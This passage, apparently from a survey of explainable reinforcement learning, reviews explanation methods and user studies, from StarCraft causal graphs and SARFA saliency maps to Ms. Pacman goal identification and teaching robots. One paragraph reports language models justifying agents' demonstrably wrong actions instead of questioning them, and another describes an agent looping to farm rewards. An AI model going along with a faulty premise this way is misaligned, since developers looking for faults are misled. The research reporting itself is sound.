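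A person draws the arrows. During the agent's training, a program uses its recorded experience to learn an equation for each effect. For example, one equation predicts the number of troops after the agent trains more of them:

troops = F(supply depots, barracks)

To answer a "why" question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the quantities that earn rewards. A long chain would overwhelm the user, so the program keeps only the first and last links, which give the action's immediate result and the goal it serves.

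To answer "why not?", the program estimates the conditions under which the agent would have chosen the other action and compares them with the current state. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot, and the user asks why it did not build a barracks. The agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 troops. The program estimates that it would have built a barracks if it had three supply depots and the same number of everything else. The program uses this difference to fill in a template, producing the explanation that the agent prefers to build a supply depot to have more of them, because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

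The goal in that sentence doesn't explain why the agent chose the depot, because building a barracks serves the same goal. The shortage of depots does explain it, but the template leaves out the most useful detail, that the agent would need three depots before building another barracks.

The graph also describes how actions affect the game, not how the network chooses between them. If a faulty agent built a depot by mistake, the program would still give a sensible reason for building it. This is a milder form of the problem with explanations learned from human commentary. Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action, and got 94.7% right in StarCraft. In five other environments, their best results ranged from 57% to 86%. According to Saulières's survey, the group's follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*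 (2020), adds a decision tree that represents the agent's policy.

### Better predictions, but no more trust

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations with 120 people recruited online, in four equal groups. Participants watched five 15-second clips of the StarCraft agent. Two groups could ask questions and see answers from the action influence model, along with the relevant part of the graph. One of these groups saw a more detailed graph that broke actions into smaller steps. A third group was told only which quantities an action was likely to increase, and the fourth saw no explanations.

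Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one:

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| Detailed action influence model | 10.20 |
| Relevant quantities | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People who saw the standard action influence model scored significantly higher than those who saw relevant quantities (p = 0.034) or no explanation (p = 0.006). People who saw the detailed version did not score significantly higher than either of those groups. The group without explanations scored only slightly above 8, the score someone would have got by answering "I don't know" every time. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the averages hardly changed. On that scoring, people with the standard model predicted about 68% of the actions correctly,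 compared with 53% for people without explanations.

The satisfaction results were more mixed. On five-point scales for completeness, detail and satisfaction, participants rated the standard model's explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant quantities. They also predicted the agent better, but did not feel they understood it significantly better (p = 0.316). Only the rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher than with video alone.

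The explanations made no significant difference to people's trust in the agent, which was measured by whether they had confidence in it and found it predictable, reliable and safe. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people needed to interact with the agent more, or that it was not a trustworthy player. If it was a poor player, a good explanation should not have increased trust. To test whether people trusted the agent appropriately, the study would have had to compare situations the agent handled well with those it handled badly.

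### Comparing two futures

Another way to answer "why not?" is to simulate what would have happened. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turn the user's suggestion into an alternative policy by adding a bonus to the agent's action values:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_user(s, a)

In the braking example, the action values were 6 for braking and 4.5 for keeping speed. A bonus of 2 would raise the value of keeping speed to 6.5, so the simulated car would keep going. The bonus shrinks as the simulation moves away from the current state, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy. A program simulates the policy with and without the bonus, translates the results into terms such as "next to a trap", and reports the consequences that occur in only one of the two cases.

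Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for an agent crossing a small grid. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information over explanations of a single action. But the best single move was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed pointless. The survey measured preferences, not whether people understood the agent.

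Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also compare two simulated routes, but relate the difference to what the agent met in training. A single action value cannot show whether it is low because of a nearby staircase or a distant goal. Alabdulkarim and colleagues train an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward c:

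U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from that source alone, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The absolute value turns a penalty of −1 into an influence of 1. The predictors learn from the agent's experience but do not affect its behaviour, so developers can use them with most training algorithms.

Suppose that γ is 0.5 and the agent loses one point for stepping onto the stairs. The influence of the stairs is 1 if the agent can step onto them with its next move, 0.5 if it needs two moves, and 0.25 if it needs three. The agent goes down around a wall, and the user asks why it did not go up:

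| | Going up | Going down |
|---|---|---|
| Moves needed to reach the stairs, at four points on the route | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 5, 5, 6, 6 |
| Average influence of the stairs | 0.375 | 0.047 |
| Average influence of the goal | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The goal has the same influence on both routes, so the program leaves it out. The stairs have more influence on the upper route, so a template produces a sentence about fearing a fall on the way up and feeling safer going down.

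Despite this wording, the calculation measures how quickly the agent could reach the stairs if it tried, because the formula always takes the largest influence available next. It does not measure fear or the risk of a fall, and an agent that never slips could walk past the stairs safely. The result therefore shows that the upper route passes closer to a danger, but not that the agent rejected it for that reason. Reward decomposition has an advantage here because its parts add up to the action value that the agent uses.

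Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well the predictors matched the policy. Choosing the action with the highest total of positive minus negative influences matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the influences matched it 76% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% in places where at least one influence was above 0.1, so the explanations may be more reliable near a goal or a danger.

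### A study in which everyone starts out wrong

To test the explanations, Alabdulkarim and colleagues asked 81 people to predict whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants did not know which. After each participant's first prediction, the researchers chose the dangerous shape to make that prediction wrong. Participants then saw their group's explanation and made two more predictions with the same dangerous shape.

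| Explanation | People who got both later predictions right |
|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average action value of each route | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Experiential Explanations were significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the other two displays. Participants also rated them significantly easier to understand than either display, and more complete and satisfying than the heat map. They had the highest average rating on every scale except the one measuring whether the explanations helped people judge when to trust the agent.

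The task suited influence predictors well because participants mainly needed to know which shape was dangerous, and the explanation named it, as in "the dangerous blue obstacles". The action values gave only two numbers, such as 9.85 and 9.69. A plain label on the dangerous shape might have worked just as well, so the study is stronger evidence for naming the relevant object than for using influence predictors.

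Alabdulkarim and colleagues also built 15 predictors for an agent that collects materials and makes tools in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. The combined predictions differed from the agent's own values by about 3% on average, but no user study tested whether people could follow explanations with so many parts. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a later method that instead generates a situation in which the agent would have done what the user wanted, which may also help people repair failures.

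### Estimating causes from recorded games

The influence predictors don't need a hand-drawn graph, but they cannot show how one part of a strategy leads to another. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, keep the graph and estimate its arrows from recorded games. They argue that labelling arrows with actions, as Madumal and colleagues did, reveals little when an agent controls many units. An arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base, for example, shows only that attacking units attack.

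Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game whose state consists of 6,912 numbers. Experts choose features that people can understand, such as the number of barracks or long-range fighters on each side. A program then considers every pair of features and estimates how a change in one would affect the other:

effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

The function f predicts how much the second feature will change. The 1 and 0 stand for two values of the first feature, usually one standard deviation above its average and the average itself, and x stands for the other features, which are held constant. Suppose the model predicts 0.3 more heavy enemy units when the agent has an average number of long-range fighters, and 0.4 fewer when it has one standard deviation more. The effect is then −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7.

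The model combines many small regression trees and produces a range of estimates. The program draws an arrow only if the middle 95% are all positive or all negative. A global graph shows the effects found across all the recorded games, and a local graph shows the direction and size of the effects in one situation. In one local graph, barracks lead to more long-range fighters, which lead to fewer heavy enemy units. This suggests why building a barracks might help.

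The estimates are causal only if the chosen features include everything that affects both ends of an arrow. Unit counts leave out the units' positions. If the agent tends to produce long-range fighters when the enemy is already trapped, the graph could attribute the enemy's losses to the fighters when the enemy's position caused them. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller reduce one such risk by including the time elapsed in the game.

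They also state that the graphs describe the policy's behaviour in recorded games and do not recover the agent's internal reasoning. The arrow from barracks to long-range fighters may reflect the agent's preferences, while the arrow from those fighters to enemy losses also depends on the rules of combat and the opponent's play. A developer looking for a fault in the policy would have to separate the agent's preferences from these other influences.

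### Eight experts and two different interfaces

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller tested CausalXRL with eight people who had each played strategy games for more than seven years. Each person answered different questions with and without local graphs. They answered correctly in 8 of 8 cases with the graphs and 4 of 8 without them.

Participants could look back at earlier states and see SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, when they did not have the graphs, but they could not look back when they did. Because the experiment compared two sets of tools, it cannot show the effect of adding a graph to an otherwise identical interface.

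The researchers call the evidence exploratory because the sample was too small for a statistical comparison. The totals suggest that each expert answered one question in each condition, which would mean that four experts succeeded only with the graph and none only without it. If the two conditions were equally good, all four cases would favor the same condition by chance one time in eight.

Some questions may also have tested whether people could read the graph. One asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy produced more heavy units. Someone might answer correctly by following an arrow from the enemy's heavy units while understanding little about why the agent acts as it does.

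Participants rated the local graphs 4.0 or more out of 5 on average for both explanation and trust. They did not give equivalent ratings for the other interface. One expert, E5, at first had trouble with two negative arrows that connected heavy units and long-range fighters in a loop. After the experimenter explained the loop, E5 saw that it represented a trade-off, where producing more of one meant producing fewer of the other. A sentence next to the graph could have prevented the misunderstanding. In a global graph, both arrows disappeared when the researchers raised the threshold from 95% to 99%, so this trade-off was less certain than other effects.

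### What a language model knows about the policy

Language models can write such sentences and answer follow-up questions, but they need information about the agent. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the method, which gives a language model rules from a decision tree, a description of the environment and some worked examples.

The researchers tested the method on agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task. One kind of agent cleared rubble as soon as it found any, while another explored every room first. In situations where both strategies led to the same next move, explanations based on the tree's rules identified the explorer's strategy 90% of the time. Explanations without the rules never identified it, even when the language model was given examples of the agent's behaviour. The model defaulted to saying that the agent would go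 straight for the rubble, because that seemed the natural way to do the task.

Some agents ignored both rubble and victims and followed a fixed route. Given examples of this behaviour, the language model predicted 65% of the next moves but never identified the reason for them. A correct prediction therefore does not guarantee a correct explanation. People may not notice incorrect explanations either, since invented facts did not significantly affect which explanations 40 participants preferred in 1,106 comparisons.

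Language models can also give bad explanations when all their facts are right. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) gave three language models 20 cases in which an agent had taken a demonstrably wrong action. The models justified the action in 16, 16 and 19 cases, citing the correct figures each time. The request invited a justification, and the models supplied one instead of questioning the action. The test was small, used older models such as GPT-4o, and concerned agents that choose actions by a method other than reinforcement learning. But a developer looking for faults could easily make the same kind of request.

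*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tested whether language models could correctly answer questions about the environments they might have to explain. In seven small environments, a program calculated exact answers to questions such as which action was best or whether the goal was still reachable. On deliberately difficult cases, the strongest of three open-weight models scored 85%, the next 70% and the smallest 43%, compared with 51% for random guessing. The strongest model scored 99% on a classic river-crossing puzzle but only 59% on scheduling jobs. Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient for explaining an agent, because a model could answer every question about the environment correctly and still be wrong about why a particular agent chose an action.

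A language model may also answer the wrong question. Besch and Gerstenberg gave their 15 stories to four models. GPT-5.2 chose the same foil as most people in 10 stories, Llama-3.1-70B in 12, and two smaller models in only six and five.

### Follow-up questions

Follow-up questions let users correct a mistaken foil. Zhang, Guo and colleagues let ten people question a language model for five minutes after reading each explanation. Participants found this helpful when the agent unexpectedly explored before clearing rubble. When the agent cleared rubble immediately, the first explanation was usually enough. Participants asked for clarification and shorter answers, and also asked what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

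The decision tree's rules may not be enough to answer that last kind of question, because the language model is given only the branch that led to the agent's action. If the user asks what would have happened without the rubble, the relevant rule may be on another branch, and the model's answer would be a guess.

A safer design has a program calculate the answer. In Kim and colleagues' system, language models write code for the alternative behaviour the user describes, and other language models check and debug it. The program can then compare the results with the agent's own behaviour. Kim and colleagues tried this on an agent that controls four connected water tanks, and themselves judged the quality of the explanations. Users would still need to check that the code matched their question.

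*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from a language model with explanations from fixed templates in a study of 131 people, though the system being explained was a planner, not a learned policy. People rated the language model as more helpful and asked half as many questions with it, but their plans were not significantly better, with average scores of 20.8 and 20.5 out of 27.

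## Four explanation methods tested on whether users can tell an agent's goal

Most of the experiments on reward bars and "why" questions tested how well people could predict an agent's next move. A developer checking a trained agent often wants to know more broadly what goal it has learned to pursue, and predicting its next move may not reveal that. A car trained to protect pedestrians and a car trained only to avoid damage to itself might both brake for someone in the road. They might act differently only when hitting a person would spare the car a worse crash.

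Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play the same game for different rewards, and asked people to work out each agent's goal from an explanation. People were right about half the time when shown short video clips. When shown a saliency map or a statement of the agent's next action, they did about as well as they would have by guessing.

### Four ways to play Ms. Pacman

In Ms. Pacman, the player moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating one of the four energy pills turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. Each agent had its own reward function:

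| Goal | Reward | Sensible strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot | Clear the maze and avoid ghosts |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or blue ghost | Eat a pill, then hunt |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive | Keep away from ghosts |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive | Run into a ghost quickly |

The last goal makes no sense to a human player. Towers and colleagues included it because developers need to recognise irrational behaviour as well as confirm that an agent behaves as intended. A programmer could accidentally create such an agent by misplacing a minus sign.

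The researchers chose 20 game situations and used each of the four methods to explain what each agent would do in each situation, which made 320 questions. They recruited 100 people online, and each answered 16 questions, four for each method. For each question, participants saw the situation and an explanation, picked one of the four goals, and rated their confidence. Someone guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

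### Clips of similar situations

The clip method assumes that an agent will behave much as it did in similar situations. A neural network turns every recorded situation into a short list of numbers, so that similar situations get similar lists. The program does the same for the current situation and looks for the closest match:

best match = the i that minimises ‖E(oᵢ) − E(ô)‖

E(oᵢ) is the list for recorded situation i, and E(ô) is the list for the situation to be explained. The program then shows what the agent did after the matching situation. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) describes an earlier version that showed two five-second clips. To find the second clip, the program skipped every frame close to the first match.

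The recordings don't need labels, but matched situations must share the features that affect the agent's behavior. For example, the agent may flee from ghosts in one situation but chase them in another that looks the same except that the ghosts are blue.

### Rewards expected at each future step

A second method splits an action value by time. Reward bars can show that an agent expects to gain coins or treasure, but not when. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, use the fact that the expected total reward equals the sum of the rewards expected at each step:

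Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

An ordinary network outputs only the total. Theirs outputs a separate number for each of the next N steps, plus one for everything later. In their example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4 points. The discount factor γ is 0.95:

| Route | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Action value |
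|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone flies down because it gets the coins sooner that way, which the two action values alone could not show.

The network learns each number from its own later predictions. Its prediction for three steps ahead should equal γ times the prediction it makes for two steps ahead after its next move. Developers can convert an existing agent by training a new network to imitate it, and in three Atari games the new agents scored about as well as the originals. But if the original agent stays in use, the explanation describes the imitation rather than the agent users are dealing with.

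In the goal experiment, participants saw a chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps and a one-sentence summary written by the language model GPT-4o. Such summaries can mislead. In an example from Towers's thesis, an agent playing Breakout had at most a 27% chance of breaking a brick at any one step, but GPT-4o wrote that it was likely to break a brick in three steps, "with a high level of confidence".

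### A saliency map for one action

The third method, SARFA, hides parts of the input as other saliency methods do, but tries to highlight only what matters to the chosen action. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) noticed that removing a chess queen can change the value of every move by a similar amount, so earlier saliency maps highlighted the queen even when it had nothing to do with the chosen move.

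SARFA converts the action values into probabilities and measures how far the probability of the chosen action falls when an object is hidden. This fall is Δp. It also checks whether hiding the object changes the balance among the other actions. K is 1 if their relative probabilities stay the same, and approaches 0 as they change:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and S is the saliency. Suppose a car can brake, keep its speed or swerve:

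| Hidden object | Brake | Keep speed | Swerve | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | | | |
| Pedestrian | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Car in the next lane | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Hiding either object reduces the probability of braking by the same amount. SARFA gives the other car a lower score because hiding it also makes swerving far more attractive than keeping speed. But a user who asks why the car braked rather than swerved needs to know about the other car.

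The fourth method stated only the agent's next action, such as moving left. Gyevnar and Towers suggest this kind of statement as a possible "no explanation" condition, because it does not explain how the agent chose that action.

### Which goals people recognised

Each method produced about 100 answers for each goal:

| Method | Overall accuracy | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
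|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clips | 53.0% | 41 right | 69 | 58 | 45 |
| Future rewards | 34.9% | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
| SARFA | 22.5% | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

Only the clips helped users identify every goal significantly more often than they would by guessing. Even so, people who watched the dot-eating agent chose "pills and ghosts" 46 times and the right answer 41 times. An agent clearing the maze of dots will eat some pills along the way, so a few seconds of play may not be enough to tell the two goals apart.

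The future-reward method mainly helped participants identify the agent that was trying to lose a life. Its expected rewards were negative and the other three agents' were positive, so participants only had to notice the minus sign. Across the other three agents, they identified the goal correctly about 30% of the time.

The charts contained clues to those three goals. The dot-eating agent earned a point every two or three steps, the ghost hunter earned one every 20 to 30 steps, and the survivor earned half a point at every step. A trained reader might have spotted the difference, although an agent's uncertainty about timing blurs the pattern by spreading distant rewards over several steps. Most participants could not use these clues. One wrote that they "hadn't got a clue how to read the charts", but another thought the method offered a better view into the agent's "mind".

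For next-action statements, the 46 correct answers for the surviving agent overstate how well participants recognized its goal, because they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers about next actions, whatever the agent's real goal. Someone who chose it that often at random would have been right about the surviving agent about 36 times in 100. The statements also gave people little information about the goal, since Towers found that agents with different goals shared the same best action in nine of the 20 situations. If we treat the answers as independent, guessing would produce an overall accuracy at least as far from 25% as the participants' accuracy about 8% of the time.

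With SARFA, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people think matter for a goal differ from those that matter to a neural network. That may be true, but if everyone had guessed, the same thing would have happened in about one experiment in three. A simpler difficulty is that ghosts matter to all of these agents, so a bright ghost on the map could be something to eat, avoid or run into.

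SARFA had done much better when people needed to find a good move. Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 experienced players, who solved 72.4% with SARFA maps and 56.7% without a map. The maps explained the move chosen by a strong chess program, so they highlighted the pieces involved in the solution. The other two methods made players worse, which only the comparison with no map could show. Players solved 40.8% with maps made using Greydanus and colleagues' method and 24.6% with those from *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*. Puri and colleagues nevertheless describe the last kind as marginally better than no map.

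### Confident answers that were wrong

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy:

| Method | Confident or very confident answers | Accuracy of those answers | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clips | 271 of 400 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Next action | 220 of 400 | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA | 188 of 400 | 24% | 3.23 |
| Future rewards | 180 of 400 | 37% | 3.01 |

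People felt they understood the agent's goal almost as well from next-action statements as from clips, but they identified it correctly about half as often. They rated the future-reward method lowest, although it led to the second most accurate answers. Ranking the methods by ratings alone would therefore correctly put clips first, but would wrongly put next-action statements above future rewards.

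For next-action statements, accuracy was 28.6% (12 of 42) among "unconfident" answers and 20.8% (10 of 48) among "very confident" ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Towers and colleagues say that accuracy fell with each increase in confidence, but it was between 28.6% and 29.7% at the three middle levels. It is safer to conclude that confidence did not predict accuracy here than that confident people did worse.

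Users' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy with the clips. Excluding five "very unconfident" answers, accuracy rose from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "very confident" ones. People may judge their own answers better when an explanation gives them useful evidence. Even with the clips, more than four in ten confident answers were wrong, which could lead a developer to look for the wrong fault.

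### Limits of the goal experiment

Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing. Each person answered only four questions per method, so one mistake could change their score for that method by 25 percentage points. The study had no attention checks after the opening questions. Towers reports that the average time per question fell from over 30 seconds at the start to about 15 at the end. Almost everyone who spent more than eight minutes on the questions scored above 35%.

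The agents also played imperfectly, which made their goals harder to infer. One participant asked about a clip, "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make a mistake?" A developer faces the same question when an agent fails, and a short clip may not answer it.

The task was meant to simulate debugging, but 61 of the 100 participants had no experience with AI. The 39 with experience were no more accurate (33.0%, against 36.2% for the others), though having studied AI is not the same as debugging agents professionally. Developers also usually know the reward function and need to find out whether the agent has learned to pursue something else. Unlike the participants, they have no list of four possible goals to choose from. A chart of expected rewards might not help them, because it describes the agent's future only in terms of the rewards it was trained on.

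The clips had an advantage because they showed several seconds of behaviour, while the next-action statements and SARFA maps covered a single moment. Participants could have worked out the goal by watching what the agent did. A developer with a simulator could get a similar view by letting the agent play on from the current situation, but the experiment did not include that comparison. The results therefore support showing people behaviour over time more strongly than they support searching old recordings.

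In an earlier study, Septon and colleagues asked people which of two goals an agent prioritised, if either. Towers reports that people answered correctly about 60% of the time with the best of that study's four methods, compared with 33% for guessing. The difficulty of identifying an agent's goal therefore extends beyond one survey and the four methods discussed in this section.

### Preferred explanations and useful ones

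In 2025, Gyevnar and Towers argued for using task measures to test whether an explanation is actionable, meaning that it changes what people do. Ratings measure only opinions, and they can depend on who answers and how the questions are worded. In an earlier survey by Towers, 26 students rated clips of similar situations 3.5 out of 5 on average, and two kinds of saliency map 2.5. One statement they rated was that they could predict the agent's next action, but they never had to predict one.

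Task measures have drawbacks too. Gyevnar and Towers point out that asking users to predict an agent's next move or goal is not a fair test of an explanation that states the answer. Testing people on the agent's next sub-goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge, would suit long tasks, but there is no agreed way to establish what an agent's sub-goal is.

The methods in the goal experiment gave people different information. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) tested whether preference and performance can diverge when the information is the same. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, they presented one policy for a simulated car in four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified text with a better layout, and a short program. Each of the 231 participants saw one format.

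Participants watched four eight-second clips of the car and predicted what it would do next, first without the explanation and then with it. They also rated their confidence in each prediction from 0.2 to 1. A correct prediction added their confidence rating to their score, and a wrong one subtracted it. Someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.8 before seeing the explanation and right with a confidence of 0.6 afterwards would improve by 1.4 points, from −0.8 to 0.6.

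People with the tree made about 1.3 more correct predictions out of four than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the ordinary text. They also improved their confidence-weighted scores by about 2.5 points more than the simplified-text group. Yet participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree.

The conflict is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. Tambwekar and Gombolay write in the abstract that people found the language explanations more usable, but the only significant advantage over the tree that they describe is that people rated the simplified text more useful. People rated both texts and the tree easier to use than the program, and no format significantly affected trust. The simplified text's disadvantage in the prediction task was also smaller for people with little computer science experience, so the best format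 may depend on the user.

Ratings can also depend on more than the explanation. Before the task, participants in half of the conditions saw the car reach a finish line and the rest saw it crash, although the same policy drove the car in both videos. People who saw the crash had a significantly worse attitude to using the "explainable agent", but were no worse at using the explanation. Users could therefore give an accurate explanation a poor rating because the agent drives badly.

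The tree had only three levels, and a person had specified its rules, so there was no opaque network to explain. A tree that accurately described a learned policy might be much larger and lose its advantage over text.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found a similar gap outside reinforcement learning, in a study of a program that taught people about Social Security decisions. People were satisfied with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but give no useful information. Actionable explanations improved their test results. Satisfaction correlated only weakly with performance.

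### Whether people would use the explanation

Ratings may still matter, because people may ignore tools they dislike. Some participants in Tambwekar and Gombolay's study did this. One disregarded the text and preferred to rely on the video, and another called the program "functionally useless". Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that developers have to balance people's willingness to use an explanation against how much it helps them. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend collecting ratings alongside task measures.

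The goal experiment lets us estimate how much an explanation's unpopularity would matter. Suppose everyone reads the next-action statement, which people preferred, and is right 28.7% of the time. If only some people read the future-reward chart, those readers are right 34.9% of the time and the rest guess. The chart would produce more correct answers overall only if at least 38% of people read it.

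Ratings measure use only indirectly. Researchers could make the explanation optional, count how often people open it, and see whether they still open it after a week. Tambwekar and Gombolay note that preferences may change as people get used to a format, and their participants spent an average of 18 minutes on the survey.

Designers can also learn from users' complaints what to fix, which they cannot learn from an accuracy score. Participants' comments on the future-reward charts suggest that many people could not read them. Towers proposes combining the charts' information with clips, so that people could see both how the agent behaves and what rewards it expects, but has not yet tested the combination.

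## Helping people teach and correct an agent

The participants in the goal experiment only had to say what an agent was trying to do. Some users also have to change an agent by rewarding it, showing it what to do or correcting its mistakes. They need to know what the agent has learned so far, which correction would help, and whether it worked.

### What observers think a learning agent is doing

A teacher who misunderstands how an agent learns can make the agent worse. Suppose someone gives a cleaning robot 1 point for each step towards the exit and nothing for steps away from it. A person would take the points as a hint to leave, but a reinforcement learning agent can earn more by stepping back and forth forever. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people created cycles like this with their feedback, because they used rewards to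 communicate. In the paper's own study, participants watched a learning agent without being able to intervene, so that the researchers could find out what people infer about one.

They first interviewed nine people, five of whom had some experience of reinforcement learning. The participants watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and said aloud what they thought was happening. The researchers divided the transcripts into 264 statements and found four themes:

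| Theme | Statements | Example of an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 23 | It wants to find the quickest route |
| Knowledge | 36 | It has memorised which tiles to avoid |
| Decision making | 50 | It is trying out different moves |
| Learning mechanisms | 18 | It is connecting actions to situations |

The four themes cover only 127 of the statements. Hilpert and colleagues mention some rarer topics, such as perception and feelings, but do not account for the other 137.

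Some of the inferences were wrong. One observer thought the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its rewards did not include safety. The video showed the agent as an elf, and the researchers asked what was going on in its "brain", which may have encouraged people to think of it as human.

For the follow-up, Hilpert and colleagues replaced the elf with a cleaning robot and added a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table. In an online study, 34 people watched six clips from early, middle and late in each robot's training. After each clip, they answered an open question about each theme, giving 816 answers in total, and rated how relevant the theme was. The average ratings were significantly above neutral at every stage. These results only weakly confirm the themes, because the questions had already introduced them, and someone who is asked what goals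 a robot has will probably name one.

The changes in people's answers over time are more informative. Early on, people often wrote that the robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings, but these answers had almost disappeared by the last clip. People's estimates of the robots' progress also followed the robots' actual progress. People were less reliable when describing how the robots learned. One person thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into quadrants, but its algorithm only adjusted a table of action values for individual squares.

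The same 34 people described how they would help each robot. In *Teaching is a Process* (2026), Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens report that rewards and punishments were only one of five kinds of help. The other four were correcting particular movements, demonstrating the task, supplying information such as a map of the room, and deliberately leaving the robot alone. The cleaning robot's algorithm could learn from a reward but could not use a map. An explanation for teachers therefore needs to cover which kinds of help the agent can use.

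### Naming what the agent has not learned

An explanation can also show a teacher a gap in the agent's training. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a program that looks for such gaps in demonstrations. Suppose a person guides a robot arm carrying a mug past a laptop five times. The mug always stays within 3 degrees of upright, but its distance from the laptop varies from 10 to 60 centimetres. The steady angle suggests that the person was paying attention to it. The varying distance could mean that the person didn't care about the laptop, or that they couldn't attend to everything at once. The program reports that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

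Twelve people gave new demonstrations after reading such a sentence, after watching the robot act on what it had learned, or with no guidance. People who watched the robot often misidentified the problem. Only the demonstrations people gave after reading the sentence improved the learned reward function on average.

This improvement depended on how the program used the demonstrations. Once it had named the laptop, it treated people's demonstrations as focused on the laptop and learned mainly about that feature. Without this adjustment, the demonstrations made the reward function slightly worse. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The sentence therefore helps partly by establishing what the person is trying to teach. The researchers also made sure that the sentence always named the right feature, whereas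 a program in ordinary use might name the wrong one.

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu had 12 people choose between pairs of simulated movements instead of guiding the arm. Telling people which feature to consider made the reward function more accurate and reduced the workload they reported. However, one participant was unsure how much to prioritise that feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all. Their concerns were reasonable, because people who consider only the laptop when answering cannot show how much it matters compared with spilling the coffee.

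### Searching for actions that would have prevented a crash

Sometimes a user wants to correct a particular failure and needs to know what the agent should have done differently. A counterfactual explanation that changes only the state may not help, because the agent may have had no way to reach the new state. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) describe a car that would have avoided a crash if it had been in either neighbouring lane, but could not have moved left because another vehicle was there. Their program, ACTER, searches for different actions that the car could have taken before the crash.

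In their highway simulation, the car can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. ACTER changes some of the last five actions, replays the drive, and assesses the new sequence by five criteria:

- Validity requires the new actions to prevent the crash when the other cars behave exactly as before.
- Proximity measures how close the new actions are to the original ones.
- Sparsity measures how many actions change.
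- Stochastic uncertainty, despite its name, is the probability of avoiding a crash when the traffic varies, so a higher score is better.
- Recency measures how long before the crash the changes come, with later changes preferred.

For choices such as "slow down" and "move right", proximity and sparsity both simply count the changes. The recency score is:

R = Σ 2i / (k(k + 1))

Here k is the number of actions considered, i is the number of steps before the crash at which a changed action occurs, and the sum covers only the changed actions. The published formula omits i, but the published scores make sense only if it is included. With five actions, changing the last one adds 1/15 and changing the first adds 5/15.

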